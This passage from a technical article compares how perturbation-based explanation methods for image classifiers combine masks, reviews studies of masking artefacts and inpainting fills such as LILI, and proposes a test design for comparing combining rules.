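Shuffling a single layer at a time gave some puzzlingly high correlations. Half of the 16 exceeded 0.5, and one reached 0.92. Meijer and Bos list the layers in inconsistent orders, so it isn't clear which one gave 0.92. They suggest that the weights in the layers with high correlations may vary so little that shuffling them hardly affects the output, but they leave the question open. Recording how much the classifier's outputs change after each shuffle would test this suggestion, because the map shouldn't change much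 if the outputs barely change.

### How much the combining rule matters

The best evidence on combining rules comes from class scores rather than distances. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) varied each part of the procedure separately, testing more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with three older networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50).

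The experiments divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid or into about 49 superpixels with the segmentation algorithm SLIC, and hid parts of it with smooth-edged masks. They used four ways of choosing the masks and five rules for combining them. The rules included LIME's regression without proximity weights, a variant of KernelSHAP, and a version of RISE that averages the output over the masks that keep a segment.

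They compute their score, Symmetric Relevance Gain, by deleting the pixels in ten steps, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important. It is the average class score in the first run minus the average in the second, so a higher value means a better ranking of pixels. The table gives the results in percent for random masks.

| Random masks | RISE | LIME, unweighted | SHAP |
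|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |

With 400 masks or more, the three rules differ by less than two points. Switching from grid cells to SLIC superpixels and scoring individual pixels instead of whole segments made a larger difference, raising RISE's average across all sampling methods from 15.9 to 18.8 and LIME's from 14.9 to 18.2.

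The two regressions fail at 50 masks because they estimate 49 coefficients and an intercept, which makes as many unknowns as masks. The rule also mattered when the masks weren't random. With 400 masks chosen to hide or show as few segments as possible, SHAP scored 17.3, while a rule based on the average drop when a segment is hidden scored 9.0. The SHAP results need some caution because the published formula multiplies the masks and outputs by the kernel but not the intercept, unlike the usual weighted regression.

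Pihlgren and Främling explained each network's top class, whose score usually changes a great deal when masks hide the object, so they didn't test nearly equal outputs. They also didn't test exponential weights, fixed-fraction selection or the raw RISE sum. Their version of RISE divides by the number of masks that actually kept a segment, which removes the coverage term. Their results suggest that replacing a rule with another gains little once the rule corrects for coverage and has enough varied outputs. These results don't contradict the arithmetic for the bee and the fly, where raw weights should fail completely.

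Average scores can also hide differences between individual maps. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of several explanation methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. LIME's maps often changed with the random seed, but its average accuracy hardly did. The insertion score measures how fast the class score recovers as important pixels return. Changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. Averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks independent random errors about 42-fold (own calculation), so a method can have a steady average and still give a user a misleading map. A test for masking artefacts should therefore compare maps of the same image before averaging.

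### Artefacts that no combining rule removes

Coverage noise and mask imprint arise when a method combines the masks. Other false structure is already in the model's outputs, because the model responds to the fill or to the shape of the hidden area. Changing the mask weights can't remove it, and neither can drawing more masks, since the same response recurs with every seed. Selection may make it worse if the masks with the most extreme distances are those whose filled areas distort the model's output most. Meijer and Bos kept RISE's way of filling hidden areas, though they call it simplistic and acknowledge that it may produce inputs outside the range the model was trained on.

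Black patches can lower a classifier's accuracy more than the loss of the object does. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Averaged over all levels of masking, accuracy was 34% when they removed the most important patches first and 18% when they removed patches at random. They attribute the lower accuracy under random removal to the scattered black squares, which look like a maze or a crossword. The shape of a single mask can also reveal the object's class, as when a classifier predicts sunglasses because the blacked-out area is shaped like them.

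Hard edges cause a related problem, because the sudden change from image to fill activates edge-detecting filters. Balasubramanian and Feizi's solution, layer masking, carries the mask through the network and, at each layer, fills a narrow border around the visible area with the average of neighbouring values. They used it with LIME on 512 photographs, then greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest. Accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 61% when LIME used grey fill and 70% with black fill. A larger fall means that the patches LIME ranked highest mattered more to the network. The surrogate was fitted the same way each time, so the gain came from how the method hid the patches. However, layer masking needs access to the network's layers, so it gives up the main advantage of perturbation-based methods.

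Replacing the hidden area with realistic content works on any model. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) introduced LILI, a version of LIME that fills hidden superpixels using LaMa, a generative inpainting model. They also tested LIME with eight simple fills, including black and several average colours, on a photograph of a plaster, which ImageNet labels "band-aid". LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important superpixel with any of these fills, but LILI did.

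Lindl and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance to check how natural the masked images look. It compares the features that a classifier extracts from two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5, and LIME-G, the earlier inpainting variant, 56.5. Filling with an older generative model was therefore worse on this measure than filling with the mean colour.

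The inpainting model may restore the object that the mask was meant to remove, so checking that the image looks natural isn't enough. In one photograph, the segmentation left thin strips of three rose hips visible, and LaMa used them to redraw the fruit. Expanding the hidden area by eight pixels removed the rose hips and sharply reduced the classifier's confidence.

The improvement in the explanations themselves was modest. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 photographs to the regions each map rated highest, then scored each crop by its size and the classifier's confidence in it, with lower scores being better. LILI averaged −1.82 at its best setting and LIME −1.63, a difference equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence (own calculation). LILI's rankings agreed slightly less between runs than LIME's (0.852 compared with 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1), and each explanation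 took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

### A comparison that would settle the question

One set of stored masks and outputs is enough to test every combining rule. For each pair of items, the tester draws 5,000 masks and stores the distances in double precision. The tester can store just each mask's coarse grid and shift, since 5,000 full-size masks would take up about a gigabyte. Dividing the masks into five sets of 1,000 gives five independent maps for each rule.

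The pairs should include some whose distances barely differ, some whose distances vary widely, and some with a few extreme distances. A few dozen pairs, chosen before anyone looks at the maps, would be much better than two.

The rules to compare are raw weights, centred weights, correlation, exponential weights, and selection of 10%, 27% and 50% of the masks from each end. Exponential weights need two versions, one with raw distances and one with distances divided by their standard deviation, because only the second is likely to concentrate the weight on a few masks.

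*Seed spread.* The rules produce maps on different scales, so their standard deviations aren't comparable. The correlation between maps from separate sets of masks is a fairer measure. The next table gives predicted correlations for the earlier example (own rough calculations, assuming hard-edged masks and normally distributed distances). In that example, 16 of 64 grid cells account equally for the distances, which average about 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.0001.

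| Rule | Expected correlation between two maps |
|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.00 |
| Centred weights | 0.92 |
| Correlation | 0.92 |
| 20ᵈ, raw distances | 0.00 |
| 20ᵈ, distances divided by their standard deviation | 0.45 |
| Selection, 10% from each end | 0.88 |
| Selection, 27% from each end | 0.90 |
| Selection, 50% from each end | 0.88 |

If these predictions hold, selection works much better than both rules Meijer and Bos tried before it, but centring would have worked at least as well.

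Each map needs two deletion curves, one for the pixels that reduce the distance and one for those that increase it, with random deletion as a baseline. The fill used for deletion should differ from the fill used to make the maps. Otherwise, a map that reflects the model's reaction to the fill would score well because the test triggers the same reaction. Deletion curves are the only measure that needs many more model calls, about 320 for eight maps with 20 steps per curve.

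To test whether each rule recovers a planted feature, the tester replaces the model with a simple formula, so the correct map is known. For example, the formula can return a distance of 0.9999 minus 0.0001 times the visible fraction of a chosen region, plus a little random noise. The tester applies every rule to these artificial distances and counts how many of the highest-scoring pixels fall inside the region. The tester then varies the average distance, the spread and the number of extreme values to find where each rule fails.

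Because the rest of the image is known to be irrelevant, this test can also measure mask imprint by correlating the map outside the region with the most heavily weighted mask. If the region has little influence on the weights, the expected correlation is that mask's weight divided by the square root of the sum of all squared weights. This is about 0.85 for the rescaled exponential weights and about 0.07 for selection at 10% (own calculations).

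Randomly reassigning the stored distances to the masks, as in the earlier check, imitates a model that ignores the input and shows how high a peak can arise by chance under each rule. Averaging many of the resulting maps also reveals any systematic bias. If some positions are more likely to be hidden than others, contrary to the Netherlands eScience Center's requirement, the average for raw weights will still show this uneven coverage, while the averages for centred weights, correlation and two-sided selection will approach zero.

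Another useful test is a model that returns exactly the same distance for every mask. Centring correctly gives a flat map, and correlation gives no result because it divides zero by zero. Selection uses the arbitrary order of the tied masks to produce a map that can look like a real explanation. Software that selects masks by rank should therefore check for ties first.

The possible results support different claims:

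| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Selection beats exponential weights, but centring and correlation do equally well | Selection reduces artefacts, but ranking isn't necessary |
| Selection also beats correlation, mainly on pairs with a few extreme distances | Ranking helps by limiting the influence of outliers, so correlating the ranks of all the masks should help too |
| Exponential weights with one fixed base work on rescaled distances | The need to retune the base came from differences in scale between pairs |
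| Raw weights do as well as selection | The outputs for that pair vary enough that there was no problem to fix |
| The rules agree with each other, but the map changes with the fill | The artefact comes from the model's reaction to the masked images |
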